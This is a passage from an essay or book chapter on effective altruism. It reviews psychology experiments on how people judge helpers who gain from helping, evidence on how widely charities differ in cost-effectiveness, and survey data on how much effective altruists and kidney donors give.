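Johnson calls his findings "mainly bad news for effective altruism", but he suggests encouraging people to shop around among charities as a remedy. If the local paper reported that the investor's programme does ten times as much good per dollar as the care worker's, readers would have the comparison that Julia's judges lacked. Some might still prefer the care worker, but they would know how much more she could have helped people by choosing the other programme.

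### What people call altruistic

An older experiment tested the everyday meaning of "altruistic" more directly. Its 164 participants read stories about helping and rated how altruistic and how praiseworthy each act was. The stories varied what the helper or the helper's close relatives stood to gain or lose, how much the recipient benefited, whether the help went beyond the helper's usual role, and whether it was intentional. All four factors consistently affected how altruistic people thought the act was, but whether the act was planned or spontaneous did not.

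Colvin is right that cost has a place in the ordinary idea of altruism, and Kaufman is right that benefit does too. But a feature can make an act seem more altruistic without being necessary, just as height helps a basketball player but isn't required, so the result doesn't support Colvin's stronger claim that true altruism involves self-sacrifice. It also suggests that people don't hold planning itself against a helper, although planning to help is not the same as comparing the cost of saving different lives.

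### From praise to desert

Experiments on what people praise can't settle the disagreement between Colvin and Kaufman. Even if every experiment had found that people praise donors only for what they give up, Colvin could say that ordinary people understand what matters in a gift, and Kaufman could say that they are making a mistake and that people die as a result.

Johnson's explanation doesn't settle the question either. If people praise sacrifice because it helps them find reliable partners, their praise serves their own interests, and a donor might deserve credit for something that is of no use to the people giving the praise. That is some reason to distrust the praise. But reliable partners often care about other people, which plausibly deserves credit.

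People rank the same gifts differently depending on whether they see them one at a time or two together, so anyone who relies on these judgments also has to choose among them. Calling one of the rankings a bias depends on a view about what should count in judging a gift.

For example, when Erlandsson and colleagues had Americans rate the doctor in Rio, they asked for impressions of *her*, including whether she seemed moral and sympathetic. Mill could agree that the doctor who endures hardship is the better person, if the hardship shows how much she is willing to give up. He would still say that forty rescues are better than five, and the ratings don't show that the participants would disagree. A patient choosing a doctor for the neighbourhood would have good reason to prefer the one who lives in luxury, because she rescues more people.

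## Experiments on helpers who gain from helping

Some people profit from helping others. Psychologists who study how people judge such helpers often cite Dan Pallotta, an American whose company ran long bicycle rides and walks for AIDS and breast cancer charities from 1994 to 2002. Pallotta's own accounts, which Jones (2013) summarises in *Buchanan*, show that the events raised $582 million. The charities kept about $306 million, and the company, a for-profit business, took $23 million in fees. Pallotta paid himself nearly $400,000 in 2001. Newman and Cain (2014) write in *Tainted Altruism* that critics attacked him when this became public and that his company soon collapsed.

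Their source is a newspaper column, Kristof's *The Sin in Doing Good Deeds* (2008), which also mentions anger about the company's spending on advertising. The timing also fits a scandal about pay poorly. In the late 1990s, POZ's *Open Wide AIDS Ride* reported that Pennsylvania's attorney general had put Pallotta's pay for 1995 at $325,000, but the company kept growing. Two of his most important charities had already left when Fortune Small Business (2002) profiled him that March, and he was still refusing to say what he earned.

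Those charities complained about disputed charges and falling returns. In the early years, about 67 cents of every dollar went to the causes. By 2001 the figure for the California ride was about 52 cents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Ride Founder Lays Off L.A. Staff*. Pallotta sued to stop the two charities from holding a rival ride, and lost. LA Weekly describes riders who swore never to support him again after the lawsuit, and others who were furious at receiving several copies of a glossy catalogue. Gajilan (2002), in *Something Had to Give*, also cites a weak economy and donor fatigue after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Avon, his partner in the breast cancer walks, announced in May 2002 that it would leave, and in August he laid off nearly all his staff. In a 2013 talk, Pallotta blamed sponsors who left because of bad publicity about overheads. His pay angered people,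 but it was one cause among several and probably not the main one.

The charities lost a great deal of money after the break. The net sum from the breast cancer walks fell from nearly $77 million in 2002 to $11 million in 2003, when Avon ran its own, according to Kristof and WuDunn in *Madison Avenue Mercies*. In GiveWell's *Uncharitable* (2008), the author had yet to see a good argument for caring how much do-gooders earn, rather than how much good they do and what it costs. But someone who cared only about good done and its cost could still have criticised Pallotta, since expenses took at least 86% of the $3.6 million raised by his 2002 Washington ride. The case can't show whether people object to a helper's gain in itself or to what it takes from the cause, but experiments can separate the two.

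### Andy at the shelter and the coffee shop

In Newman and Cain's first experiment, 162 participants read about Andy, a man with a crush on Kim. He volunteers for many hours a week at her workplace purely to impress her, does a good job, and eventually gets a date. Some participants read that Kim worked at a homeless shelter, others that she worked at a coffee shop. All of them rated Andy's morality on a scale from 1 to 9.

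Participants rated Andy less moral at the shelter (4.75) than at the coffee shop (5.62). Newman and Cain call this the tainted-altruism effect, in which people think worse of someone who gains by doing good than of someone equally selfish who does no good. A third group read both versions. They thought Andy did more good at the shelter, but rated him about as moral there (5.11) as at the coffee shop (5.33). People therefore seem to drop the penalty when they see the two cases together, though they don't give Andy extra credit for feeding the homeless.

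Newman and Cain's explanation is that people think about counterfactuals, or what might have happened instead. They compare Andy at the shelter with a volunteer who comes for the sake of the homeless, and he looks bad by comparison. They don't make that comparison when he is at the coffee shop, because nothing there makes them think about charity.

The researchers tested this with Frank Mulberry, a department-store owner who wants good publicity, much like the restaurant owner who gives to be in the local paper. Participants rated him 5.70 if he gave millions to charity and 6.34 if he spent them on advertising. When the researchers reminded other participants of the option he had not taken, his rating rose to 6.53 as a donor who could have bought advertising and fell to 5.49 as an advertiser who could have given to charity.

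The original samples were small, and the first Mulberry difference was only borderline statistically significant. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated the experiment with 501 Americans chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. They found a larger gap, 5.28 for the donation against 6.76 for the advertising, and the reminders reversed it again. Participants also thought Mulberry more deceptive when he gave to the hospital, though the story didn't mention him lying.

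Both teams also asked people to imagine running a charity and hiring a fundraiser. "Daniel P.", whom Newman and Cain evidently modelled on Pallotta, charged 5% of what he raised, while his rival charged a flat $10,000. In one choice, the charity would receive $1.1 million through Daniel, who would earn $55,000, or $1 million through the rival. On average, participants in the 2014 study would have given up about $173,000 of the charity's money to avoid hiring Daniel. People who imagined running a corporation and raising money from investors would have given up only $59,000. Alcala and colleagues found a similar pattern.

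The money was imaginary, but this is a cleaner test than the real Pallotta case because Daniel's fee took nothing from the charity. Participants who turned him down accepted less money for the charity so that he would earn less.

### Credit that the helper hasn't paid for

Newman and Cain left open why people compare Andy with an unselfish volunteer in one setting and with nobody in the other. Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, suggests that people are protecting the praise, trust and status that helpers receive, which he calls social rewards. In his theory, they judge a helper in three steps:

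1. They decide how much credit the helper deserves. Costly help earns more, because it is better evidence that the helper cares about others.
2. They decide how much credit the helper is claiming. They treat helping as a claim to credit unless the helper makes clear that it isn't one.
3. They compare the two. Someone who claims more than they deserve seems to be cheating, so people rate them below someone who neither helped nor claimed anything.

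Hafenbrädl tested the theory in six experiments with 4,732 adults in the United States and Spain. In the first, 798 people read either the original story about Andy or a new version. In the new one, Kim interviews Andy for the volunteer job, and he tells her he is only there because he wants to date her.

| Andy's morality, from 1 to 9 | Homeless shelter | Coffee shop |
|---|---|---|
| Newman and Cain, original story | 4.75 | 5.62 |
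| Hafenbrädl, original story | 4.63 | 5.33 |
| Hafenbrädl, Andy tells Kim his motive | 5.07 | 5.09 |

The penalty vanished when Andy was honest with Kim, as the theory predicts, but about a third of the change came from participants thinking less of him in the coffee-shop version. In the honest version, others at the shelter still believe he enjoys volunteering, so a stricter test would have him be honest with everyone there.

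A helper can also avoid the penalty by keeping quiet. In another experiment, Tom cleans up a beach because guests at his resort demand it. People rated him 6.53 if he advertised the clean-up, 6.98 if he kept it to himself, and 7.15 if he renovated the resort's kitchen instead. In an earlier version, Tom removed 30 tons of rubbish rather than 1.5, and people rated him higher than a Tom who built a road instead, even when he advertised the clean-up. The alternative project differed between the two versions as well as the amount of rubbish, but it seems a large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty.

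The strongest result for openness comes from a story about Alex, who owns a small drug company. She expects a $7 million profit from a new drug and plans to give the drug free to poor people abroad. She scored 6.32 when she told potential lenders about the free drugs but not the profit, and 7.99 when she told them about both. In a version with no charitable plan, she scored 7.45. So people preferred a profitable good deed to a purely selfish one as long as she was open about the profit. Some of them may simply have disliked her hiding $7 million from lenders, though Hafenbrädl tried to prevent this by making the loans risk-free at a fixed interest rate.

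The last experiment used real money, though only 30 cents per person. Participants chose how much to send to a stranger. Hafenbrädl tripled whatever they sent, and the stranger decided how much to give back, so sending more showed more trust. Some of the strangers had refused to donate a bonus payment to charity until he offered them a larger bonus for doing so. Participants then learned what their stranger had done and read a message from them:

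| What participants learned about the stranger | Change in the amount sent |
|---|---|
| Donated for a bonus, and mentioned only the donation | −5.6 cents |
| Donated for a bonus, and admitted it | −2.6 cents |
| Kept the money, and didn't mention it | −4.6 cents |
| Nothing about any donation | +1.1 cents |

Admitting the bonus restored only part of the lost trust. The gap between the first and third rows is too small to show that people trusted the boastful donors less than those who gave nothing. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that honesty helps than to the original tainted-altruism effect.

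### Gains that are a motive and gains that are a by-product

Andy, Mulberry and Tom all help *in order to* gain. Many helpers gain without having aimed to, and Carlson and Zaki, in *Good deeds gone bad* (2018), tested whether people see a difference. Their participants read, for example, that Jane gave blood to get a gift card, or that she gave blood and received a gift card as a result. In the second of their two studies, 406 people rated such acts from −5 (extremely selfish) to +5 (extremely altruistic):

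| What came of the good deed | As its motive | As a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| Material gain, such as a gift card | −0.96 | 2.66 |
| Social gain, such as impressing friends | −0.48 | 2.65 |
| Feeling good | 2.89 | 3.22 |
| Helping someone | 3.80 | 3.25 |

Neutral acts, such as going to the cinema, scored 0.32. People therefore thought giving blood for a gift card was more selfish than watching a film, but they still called giving blood altruistic if the card was a by-product. They hardly minded good feelings, even as a motive. Similarly, Hafenbrädl's participants rated people who had bought a novel or gone for a hike above those who helped for praise, popularity, trust or status, but below those who helped in order to feel good.

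These results suggest that most people think a donor can enjoy giving and still be an altruist. They agree more with Singer, who treats the giver's happiness as a welcome addition, than with Colvin, who complains that effective altruists get meaning and a clear conscience in return for their money.

### Donors who describe their own motives

A good motive can count against donors if they announce it themselves. In *Charity or Solidarity?* (2026), Trenfield, Szanton and colleagues ran seven studies with 1,690 people about donors motivated by either generosity or justice. When the researchers described the motives, participants thought the generous donors were warmer and quicker to give than those motivated by justice, and in some studies more moral. But when the donors explained their own motives on a charity's "donor wall", participants thought the generous ones were less moral and keener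 to improve their reputations.

The final study compared the two sources directly. Donors of both kinds seemed less moral, less warm and less competent when they described their own giving, and the drop was larger for the generous donors. Trenfield and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious because they know how much praise generosity attracts. The study didn't include donors who announced a gift without stating a motive, so the penalty may be mostly for talking about the gift at all.

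### What this suggests about the name

Hafenbrädl's theory offers a psychological explanation for the appropriation objection. Someone who calls himself an altruist seems to claim a good deal of credit. If he adds that he aims for large effects with little sacrifice, he seems to have given up very little for that credit, and listeners may think worse of him than of someone who never mentioned charity. If that is why they are annoyed, he could avoid offending them by saying that his giving takes little sacrifice and that he doesn't expect admiration for it. Kaufman came close to this when he said he would count less sacrifice as an improvement.

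This is an inference, because none of these studies tested the label "effective altruist". The helpers in them also differ from most effective altruists. Andy wants something for himself, while the investor wants to help strangers and doesn't miss the money. Carlson and Zaki's results suggest that people would judge the investor kindly if they believed him. But he would be claiming a good motive, whereas Andy admits to a selfish one. Trenfield and colleagues' findings suggest that the investor might do better to let someone else describe his motives.

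Colvin's reaction is a reason to doubt that openness would be enough, since she objected even though Singer didn't pretend that his banker was suffering. The theory can explain her objection, because Singer still used the word "altruism" and so, in her eyes, still claimed the credit. An experiment could test that explanation by describing the same comfortable donor as an "effective altruist" to some people and an "effective giver" to others.

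### A sound rule or a costly bias

Newman and Cain call the reaction a bias. Hafenbrädl thinks it is useful, because praise would lose its value if people could get it without caring about anyone. Saving praise for help that requires sacrifice also encourages people to help when they have nothing to gain. The manager of a homeless shelter has good reason to want to know which volunteers would keep coming if Kim changed jobs.

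That is a good argument for giving Andy less credit than an unselfish volunteer, but a weaker one for rating him below the man at the coffee shop, who deceives people about his motives just as much. Faking concern for the homeless may be worse than faking an interest in coffee, since it can win trust that is easier to abuse. But if people who help for mixed reasons expect to look worse than people who don't help, some of them will stay away, and the shelter will have fewer volunteers.

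Openness would reduce that harm if it reliably removed the penalty, but Daniel P. was penalized even though the people deciding whether to hire him could see his fee. Hafenbrädl sees no quick fix for fundraisers like Pallotta as long as donors regard a charity's necessary expenses as selfish gains for its staff.

The rule works worst in decisions like that one, because hiring a fundraiser doesn't mean praising him. The head of a charity can think Daniel is greedy, refuse him an award, and still hire him because the charity will end up with more money.

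## Measurements of how much charities differ

Choosing a charity by its results is worth the trouble only if charities differ a good deal and donors can find out which ones do more good. The tenfold gap between the retired teacher's two eye clinics was invented. If one clinic charged $100 for an operation and the other $110, she could pick either and lose less than a tenth of the good her gift could do. If nobody could tell which clinic did more, the argument for judging gifts by their results might be sound, but she couldn't use it.

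### The guide dog and the eye operation

The best-known example of a large gap compares guide dogs with trachoma surgery. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, Ord (2013) compared two ways of spending $40,000. The money would train one guide dog and its owner in the United States, or it would cure more than 2,000 people in Africa of blindness from trachoma, at less than $20 a patient. Trachoma can turn the eyelashes inwards until they scrape the eye. Singer made the same comparison in his 2013 TED talk, but put the cost of curing a patient at $20 to $50.

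But surgeons can't cure blindness from trachoma. They operate on people who may go blind later, as GiveWell's *Surgeries performed vs. cases of blindness prevented* (2009) had explained four years before Ord's essay. The eyelashes can turn in again after 40 to 60% of operations. A doctor who is married to Ord reconstructed his figure in the comments on *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017). An operation cost $7.14 per eye, and doubling that for two eyes and dividing by a 77% success rate gives about $18.50 to correct one person's eyelashes. The cost of preventing a case of blindness also depends on how many patients would otherwise have gone blind, and nobody had good data on that.

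| Assumption | Cost per case of blindness prevented | Cases per guide dog ($40,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Every successful operation saves someone's sight | Under $20 | Over 2,000 |
| The doctor's own estimate | About $100 | 400 |
| Half of patients would go blind, and half of operations fail | $80–240 | 167–500 |
| One in twenty would go blind, and half of operations fail | Over $1,000 | Under 40 |

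Singer admitted that he should have said "preventing" and that he hadn't checked Ord's claims carefully enough. He added that the point would be just as strong if the number were 400, or even 40. He is right if the only choice is between the dog and the operations. The price matters more to someone choosing between eye surgery and malaria nets. It also matters to the case against Snowden's gift to her library, because at the highest price in the table, her million dollars could have protected the sight of fewer than 1,000 people rather than 10,000.

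Effective altruists have mostly stopped using the comparison between guide dogs and eye surgery. Kaufman gave a practical reason in *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention*: if the comparison persuades someone to pay for eye surgery, there is no charity with strong evidence behind it to recommend.

### How wide the spread is

Ord's broader evidence came from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 survey of what health programmes cost and achieve. It measures illness in disability-adjusted life years, which add the years lost to early death to the years lived in poor health, with the latter weighted by severity. Deafness has a weight of 0.333, so someone who is deaf for ten years and then dies five years early loses 5 + (10 × 0.333) = 8.33 of these years. The Swarthmore student objected to weights of this kind. Ord grants that other reasonable choices could change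 a figure by up to a factor of two, but he thinks this hardly matters when programmes differ by a factor of a hundred.

The 108 programmes in Ord's data ranged from 0.02 to 300 healthy years gained per $1,000, with a median of 5. The best was 15,000 times as good as the worst and 60 times as good as the median. Ord warned that the true differences might be smaller. He calculated that if the best programmes were ten times worse than they looked and the worst ten times better, the best would still be 150 times as good as the worst.

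The worst programme is a poor standard of comparison, though, because few donors would pick it. Someone who chose at random would get the average, which is several times the median because a few excellent programmes pull it up. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (2023) made this comparison for several other sets of data:

| Programmes | Top 2.5% compared with the median | Top 2.5% compared with the average |
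|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries (Ord's source) | 52 times | 11 times |
| Public health in the UK | 120 times | 15 times |
| US social policies that did some good | 68 times | 16 times |
| Schooling in poor countries | 220 times | 20 times |
| Cutting greenhouse gases | 18 times | 8 times |
| Schooling in the UK | 2.3 times | 2.2 times |

Most of these gaps are partly due to chance errors in measurement. Suppose ten clinics each cure ten people per $1,000, but researchers' errors produce estimates ranging from five cures to twenty. A donor who picks the clinic with the highest estimate expects twenty cures per $1,000 and gets ten. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is worst where the estimates are least reliable. In 2011 GiveWell checked one of the survey's estimates and found mistakes that had made it wrong by a factor of around 100, more than Ord had allowed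 for.

The 2006 survey estimated that bed nets provide 90 healthy years of life per $1,000. GiveWell's 2022 estimate works out at about six. The figure fell partly because other donors had already paid for the best opportunities, but 80,000 Hours thinks the main reason is that the early figure was unreliable. Six is barely above the survey's median. GiveWell still ranks nets among the best programmes it knows, so the survey probably overestimated the benefits of ordinary programmes too.

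After allowing for such errors, 80,000 Hours guesses that the best measurable programmes within a field are three to ten times as good as the average one. The teacher's invented gap is at the top of that range. The guess is based on one researcher's judgment rather than a calculation, but 80,000 Hours is part of the movement and had reason to prefer the bigger number.

The evidence for differences between countries is stronger. Even the top 2.5% of British public health programmes produced fewer healthy years per pound than the average programme in poor countries. This comparison supports the lesson of the guide dog example better than the example itself does.

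### How $3,000 saves a life

GiveWell estimated that its grants from 2022 to 2024 saved lives at an average cost of $3,500 each for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their children, and $5,500 for bed nets. It updated these figures in November 2025. Saving a life with bed nets costs far more than the price of one net, about $6, because most children who sleep under a net would have survived without it.

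For one grant in Nigeria, GiveWell (2024) explained how $3,000 could save a life. The money pays for medicine that young children take each month during the malaria season:

| Step | Result | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Divide $3,000 by $1.37, the cost of delivering a monthly course | 2,189 courses | The charity's costs |
| Divide by 4.4 courses per child | 498 children treated | The length of the season in each state |
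| Apply the malaria death rate to these children and to older ones whom the programme also protects | 4.1 deaths expected in a year | Mortality data, and an assumption about how far treatment slows the spread of malaria |
| Count only deaths in the malaria season, about 70% | 2.9 deaths | A rough estimate from official guidance and one study |
| Apply a 46% reduction | 1.3 lives saved | Studies of the medicine |
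| Subtract the effect of other funders moving their money elsewhere | 1.0 life saved | A forecast of what those funders will do |

The first two steps are close to bookkeeping, the fifth relies on research, and the last is an informed guess. An error at any step affects the final estimate. For example, GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) mentions a study of large programmes that found smaller effects than the trials had. If the true reduction were 23% rather than 46%, saving a life would cost $6,000. The cost also varies by place. In March 2024 GiveWell paid the same charity to hand out the same medicine at an estimated $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo.

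The six steps involve no moral judgments, except perhaps the choice to count every child's life equally. GiveWell does make moral judgments when it compares saving lives with other kinds of help. GiveWell (2025) assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year, 30 to sparing a child a lifetime of disability from clubfoot, and 134 to saving a five-year-old's life. On this scale, treating five children for clubfoot (150) does slightly more good than saving one five-year-old. Many thoughtful people would disagree with that ranking, and trials could not prove them wrong.

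GiveWell calls its approach to these weights unsatisfactory. In early 2019 they came mostly from its staff, who valued a child's life at 48. GiveWell raised the figure to 100 after the research group IDinsight surveyed 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya, and later adjusted it for age using the opinions of about 70 large donors. Saving a child came to count for about twice as much relative to raising incomes, without any new evidence about nets or medicine. Many people in the survey chose saving lives over any amount of cash offered, so their answers give no rate for trading one against the other. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that new pilots in 2025 found the same refusal, which many people explained as a matter of principle.

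### Results that nobody can measure

Philanthropists have done some of their most valuable work by funding research and campaigns, which are hard to test in a trial. A donor who relied only on the technical kind of evidence Crary criticises would overlook a promising campaign because nobody could quantify its effects.

The outcome view compares gifts by the good that donors can reasonably expect, whether or not anyone has measured it. GiveWell has moved away from its best-tested charities. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, 71% of the $427 million it directed that year went to other programmes, including research and work on government policy. But the further donors move from measured results, the more they depend on somebody's judgment, and the less they can claim that evidence determined their choice.

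### Harms left out of the count

In 2024 the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar attacked effective altruism in Wired magazine, partly for neglecting the harm that aid can do. One of his examples is that people sometimes use donated bed nets for fishing, which could lead to overfishing. John Q (2024) repeats this example in *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people* and takes Wenar's central premise to be that development aid is generally counterproductive, whoever pays for it.

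About 19% of the American social policies that 80,000 Hours examined left people worse off. Health programmes rarely had negative results in its data, but those studies mostly measured only the outcome the programme was meant to improve. GiveWell (2017) says it adjusts its estimates up or down for side effects such as drug resistance, but can't calculate these adjustments precisely.

Harms are results too, so Wenar's examples are a reason to count more carefully rather than to stop counting. In the Nigerian estimate, treating 498 children saves about 1.3 lives before the adjustment for other funders. To cancel this benefit, the missing harms would have to be as bad as more than one death for every 498 children treated. Overfishing could conceivably do that much harm to a village that lives on fish, but someone would have to show that it does.

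A reader of Wenar's *Open Letter to Young EAs* complained that he asks people to picture the harms of acting but not the more likely harms of doing nothing, such as children dying of malaria because donors became discouraged. This reply is strong for anyone who thinks the two kinds of harm are equally bad, but weaker for non-utilitarians who share Pummer's concern about whom a programme might harm.

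Wenar also asks whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a boy in Malawi, when other people invented the bed net. *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique of Effective Altruism* answers that one event can have several causes. That seems right, and a donor choosing a charity needs to know only what the extra money will change, which may not be what the donor expects. If someone earmarks $50 for vitamin A, GiveWell may put $50 less of its other money into vitamin A and spend it on nets instead, so the gift in effect pays for nets.

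### Institutions and politics

Governments can do far more good or harm than most donors. Countries working together eradicated smallpox for about $1.5 billion, which Ord puts at less than $15 per life saved so far. In 2025 GiveWell made 25 grants, worth $53 million, to meet urgent needs after cuts to foreign aid. Critics can reasonably ask why donors should pay for bed nets one at a time when a policy change could do much more good. Lechterman, in *Being Good in a World of Uncertainty*, argues for a broader idea of effectiveness and wants effective altruists to think harder about reforming global institutions.

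Reforms are hard to compare with other gifts. At $3,000 a life, $3 million spent on malaria medicine would save 1,000 people. A $3 million campaign for a reform that would save 100,000 people would be the better gift if the money had more than a 1% chance of deciding whether the reform happened. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance. Results are still the right basis for comparing these gifts, but two careful donors could rank them in opposite orders, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

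### Measuring what the giver loses

Judging gifts by sacrifice instead of results also involves uncertainty. Anyone can see how much a donor gave, but the same sum can be a much bigger loss to one donor than to another. Suppose two care workers each earn $30,000 and give $3,000, but one lives rent-free with her parents and the other is paying for her son's medicine. Their receipts would not show this difference. Jesus could rank the widow above the rich men only because he knew how much she had left.

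GiveWell's scale allows a rough comparison of donors' losses because it values changes in consumption by proportion. GiveWell didn't design the scale for donors, so this assumes that the same rule holds for them, and that each gift comes entirely out of a year's spending. The care worker, who gives a tenth of her income, then loses about 0.15 units, and the investor, who gives a hundredth of his, loses about 0.015. Her loss is ten times his, even though he gives ten times as much money. The rule leaves out savings, debts and children, which often determine how hard it is to give.

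On the same scale, saving a child between one and four years old is worth 127 units. If the care worker's $3,000 went to a programme as good as the one in Nigeria, it would do more than 800 times as much good as she lost by giving it. If GiveWell's estimate were ten times too high, the gift would still do about 80 times as much. An error that large could easily change which charity she should choose, but it would hardly affect whether the gift did more good than she lost.

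Smaller differences are less reliable. GiveWell doesn't think its models can distinguish between programmes whose costs per life saved differ by only a few hundred dollars, and it doesn't assume that the next donation does the most good at the charity with the lowest average cost. A woman who lost a brother to malaria could therefore choose mosquito nets over vitamin A supplements for his sake, and nobody could be confident that she had done less good.

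## Studies and lives of people who give a great deal

Colvin and Kaufman would have less to argue about if the people who give up the most also did the most good. One way to check is to compare people known for a sacrifice with people committed to getting results. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 65 people who had given a kidney to a stranger and 119 who called themselves effective altruists, and compared both groups with 176 members of the public of similar age, sex and nationality.

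Participants filled in several questionnaires about their values. One measured "impartial beneficence", the belief that people should do as much good as they can, whoever benefits. Another part of the same questionnaire measured "instrumental harm", the belief that it can be right to harm a few people for the good of many. These were some of the results:

| Compared with the public | Effective altruists | Organ donors |
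|---|---|---|
| Breadth of moral concern | Higher | Higher |
| Impartial beneficence | Highest of the three groups | Higher |
| Instrumental harm | Much higher | About the same |
| Concern for friends and family | Lower | About the same |
| Family loyalty | Lower | About the same |
| Group loyalty | About the same | Higher |
| Heroism | Lower | About the same |

The organ donors and the effective altruists both cared more than the public about foreigners, stigmatised people and even villains. The donors had made a large sacrifice and the effective altruists aim at large results, but both believe that strangers matter a great deal. However, the effective altruists valued heroism less than the donors did. Law and colleagues suggest, and Kaufman would probably agree, that effective altruists may prefer large-scale results to individual sacrifice.

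The gap on instrumental harm is large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average effective altruist was more accepting of it than about five in six members of the public. The movement's main texts reject instrumental harm, and MacAskill and Pummer's definition excludes doing good by violating constraints. Some participants may have agreed with the statements because they see themselves as people who follow arguments about consequences, without being any more willing to hurt anyone.

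More surprisingly, people who had given a kidney to a stranger scored higher than the public on loyalty to their own group. On a second questionnaire, which measures loyalty differently, both they and the effective altruists scored lower than the public. The result evidently depends on how researchers ask, but it does count against the idea that people who are generous to strangers must be cold towards their own group.

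An earlier study of donors had partly similar results. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 kidney donors with 58 similar people who hadn't donated. The donors scored higher on impartial beneficence but not on instrumental harm. They also cared more about preventing harm, a difference that Law and colleagues didn't find. Marsh worked on both studies, and some of the same donors may have taken part in both, so the studies aren't fully independent.

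In an exploratory analysis, Amormino and colleagues also found that the donors valued security less than other people did. If that is right, the risk of an operation may be a smaller sacrifice for them than for most of us. The people most willing to make a sacrifice may be those who lose least by it, which is the same difficulty Wolf's saint raises when he cheerfully gives up his hot fudge sundae.

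### Values, empathy and where the money goes

Law and colleagues also gave participants sixteen choices between a charity with a larger effect, such as saving lives, and one with a smaller effect, such as improving lives. Among the effective altruists, those who believed more strongly in impartial beneficence were no more likely to choose the charity with the larger effect.

Law and colleagues conclude that believing in impartiality doesn't necessarily lead people to act on it when real money is involved, but their task gives limited support for that conclusion. The researchers picked one of each participant's choices at random and donated a dollar accordingly, but the dollar wasn't the participant's, so nobody gave anything up. The sample was also small enough that the study could have missed a weak link. Effective altruists with a wider circle of moral concern did choose the more effective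 charities more often, as did those who cared more about preventing harm.

Neither impartial beneficence nor breadth of concern predicted what share of their income the effective altruists said they gave away. These values seem more closely related to where such people think money should go than to how much they give. MacAskill's definition makes the same distinction.

A companion paper, *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026), used the same 360 people. The organ donors reported more empathic concern than the public and were more aware of their own emotions. The effective altruists did better than the public on reasoning problems and enjoyed hard thinking more, but were worse at identifying the emotions in written statements. They also tended to score a little lower on the other measures of empathy, though these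 differences were too small to be statistically clear.

That partly fits the popular suspicion of donors who compare charities, which Montealegre and colleagues found in their experiments. But among effective altruists, the more empathetic people chose effective charities more often, and so did the better reasoners.

Effective altruists who reasoned better reported giving away a smaller share of their income. Law and colleagues wonder whether reasoning guides where people give rather than how much, and whether it makes people more aware of what else they could do with the money. They ran many tests on these groups, so this result could easily be a fluke.

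The donors agreed less than the public did with statements about the importance of getting the most from each gift, but they picked the more effective charity more often in the sixteen choices. Someone like Colvin could find this encouraging, because it suggests that people can do well by the outcome view's standard without thinking in its terms. But the donors may just have found saving lives more moving than improving them.

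Neither paper can show what made anyone generous. The researchers recruited effective altruists through the movement's forum, Singer's Twitter account and Giving What We Can's online chat, which probably attracted the keenest members. They dropped 87 of the 206 people who finished the survey for failing attention checks or sharing an internet address with another respondent. Most of the effective altruists were men and most of the donors were women, so some of the differences between the groups may be due to sex. To qualify, a donor had to have undergone surgery, which the researchers verified, while an effective altruist only had to say that they were one.

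### How much members give

The effective altruists in the 2026 paper reported giving away an average of 15.6% of their income, compared with 10.5% for the organ donors and 3.7% for the public. If these figures are accurate, the effective altruists and the organ donors both make unusually large sacrifices. The effective altruists also give a larger share of their income than the organ donors, even though effective altruists are known for impact and organ donors for sacrifice.

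Larger surveys suggest that most members of the movement give much less. A survey of the movement by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that the median respondent gave 3.23% of their income in 2018, and that 20% gave a tenth or more. The movement's many students lower these figures only slightly. Among respondents in full-time work who earned over $10,000, the median was 3.38%, and 24% gave a tenth or more.

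In 2019, 1.3% of donors gave 60% of the total, according to Rethink Priorities' survey. The median gift was $528 and the average was $7,516. Donors gave an average of about 9% of their income, several times what Americans typically give. A critic can therefore accurately cite the median, and a defender the average. After 2020, the survey stopped asking people how much they gave, so these are the latest such figures.

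People who take Giving What We Can's pledge promise to give 10% of their income, but in the 2018 survey the median pledger had given 7.22%. Rethink Priorities pointed out that some were students or unemployed, and others had only just signed. Whitfield (2025) reports in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* that only about 30% of pledgers are still recording donations with the organisation five years after they start.

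Pledgers don't have to record their gifts, so some of the other 70% may be giving without recording it. Whitfield's team followed up 50 people who had recorded nothing for 2023 and had ignored an earlier survey. Six replied with a figure, and all six had given nothing to highly effective charities that year. Two more said they had given but didn't know how much. If the six were typical, only about 40% of pledgers gave to such charities in 2023, but six people are a very weak basis for that estimate. Most of those who replied either meant to give later or said they had too little income.

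Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that pledgers drop out faster than the organisation had thought, but those who stay give more over time. The organisation still expects the average new pledger to donate about $100,000 over a lifetime. Given the dropout rate, many of the people who made the 11,000 pledges advertised on the movement's home page have probably stopped giving.

These percentages are only a rough guide to sacrifice. Someone who gives 3.23% of their income loses about 0.05 units under the rule that put the care worker's loss at 0.15, while someone who gives half loses 1. The second person gives about fifteen times the share of income but loses about twenty times as much. Colvin's complaint about comfortable donors therefore fits the typical survey respondent fairly well, but not the heaviest givers. It may also be unfair to members who took a lower salary to work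 for a charity, since the pay they gave up doesn't count as a donation.

Effective altruism doesn't require its members to sacrifice much, and most haven't. Over half of those surveyed in 2017 saw it as a duty, so members seem to sacrifice little whether or not they see it that way.

### Zell Kravinsky's money and his kidney

Individual lives can show what happens when someone takes personal sacrifice or impact to an extreme, which averages can't. They can also prove that a combination of the two is possible, but not how common it is, particularly since journalists write about people because they are unusual.

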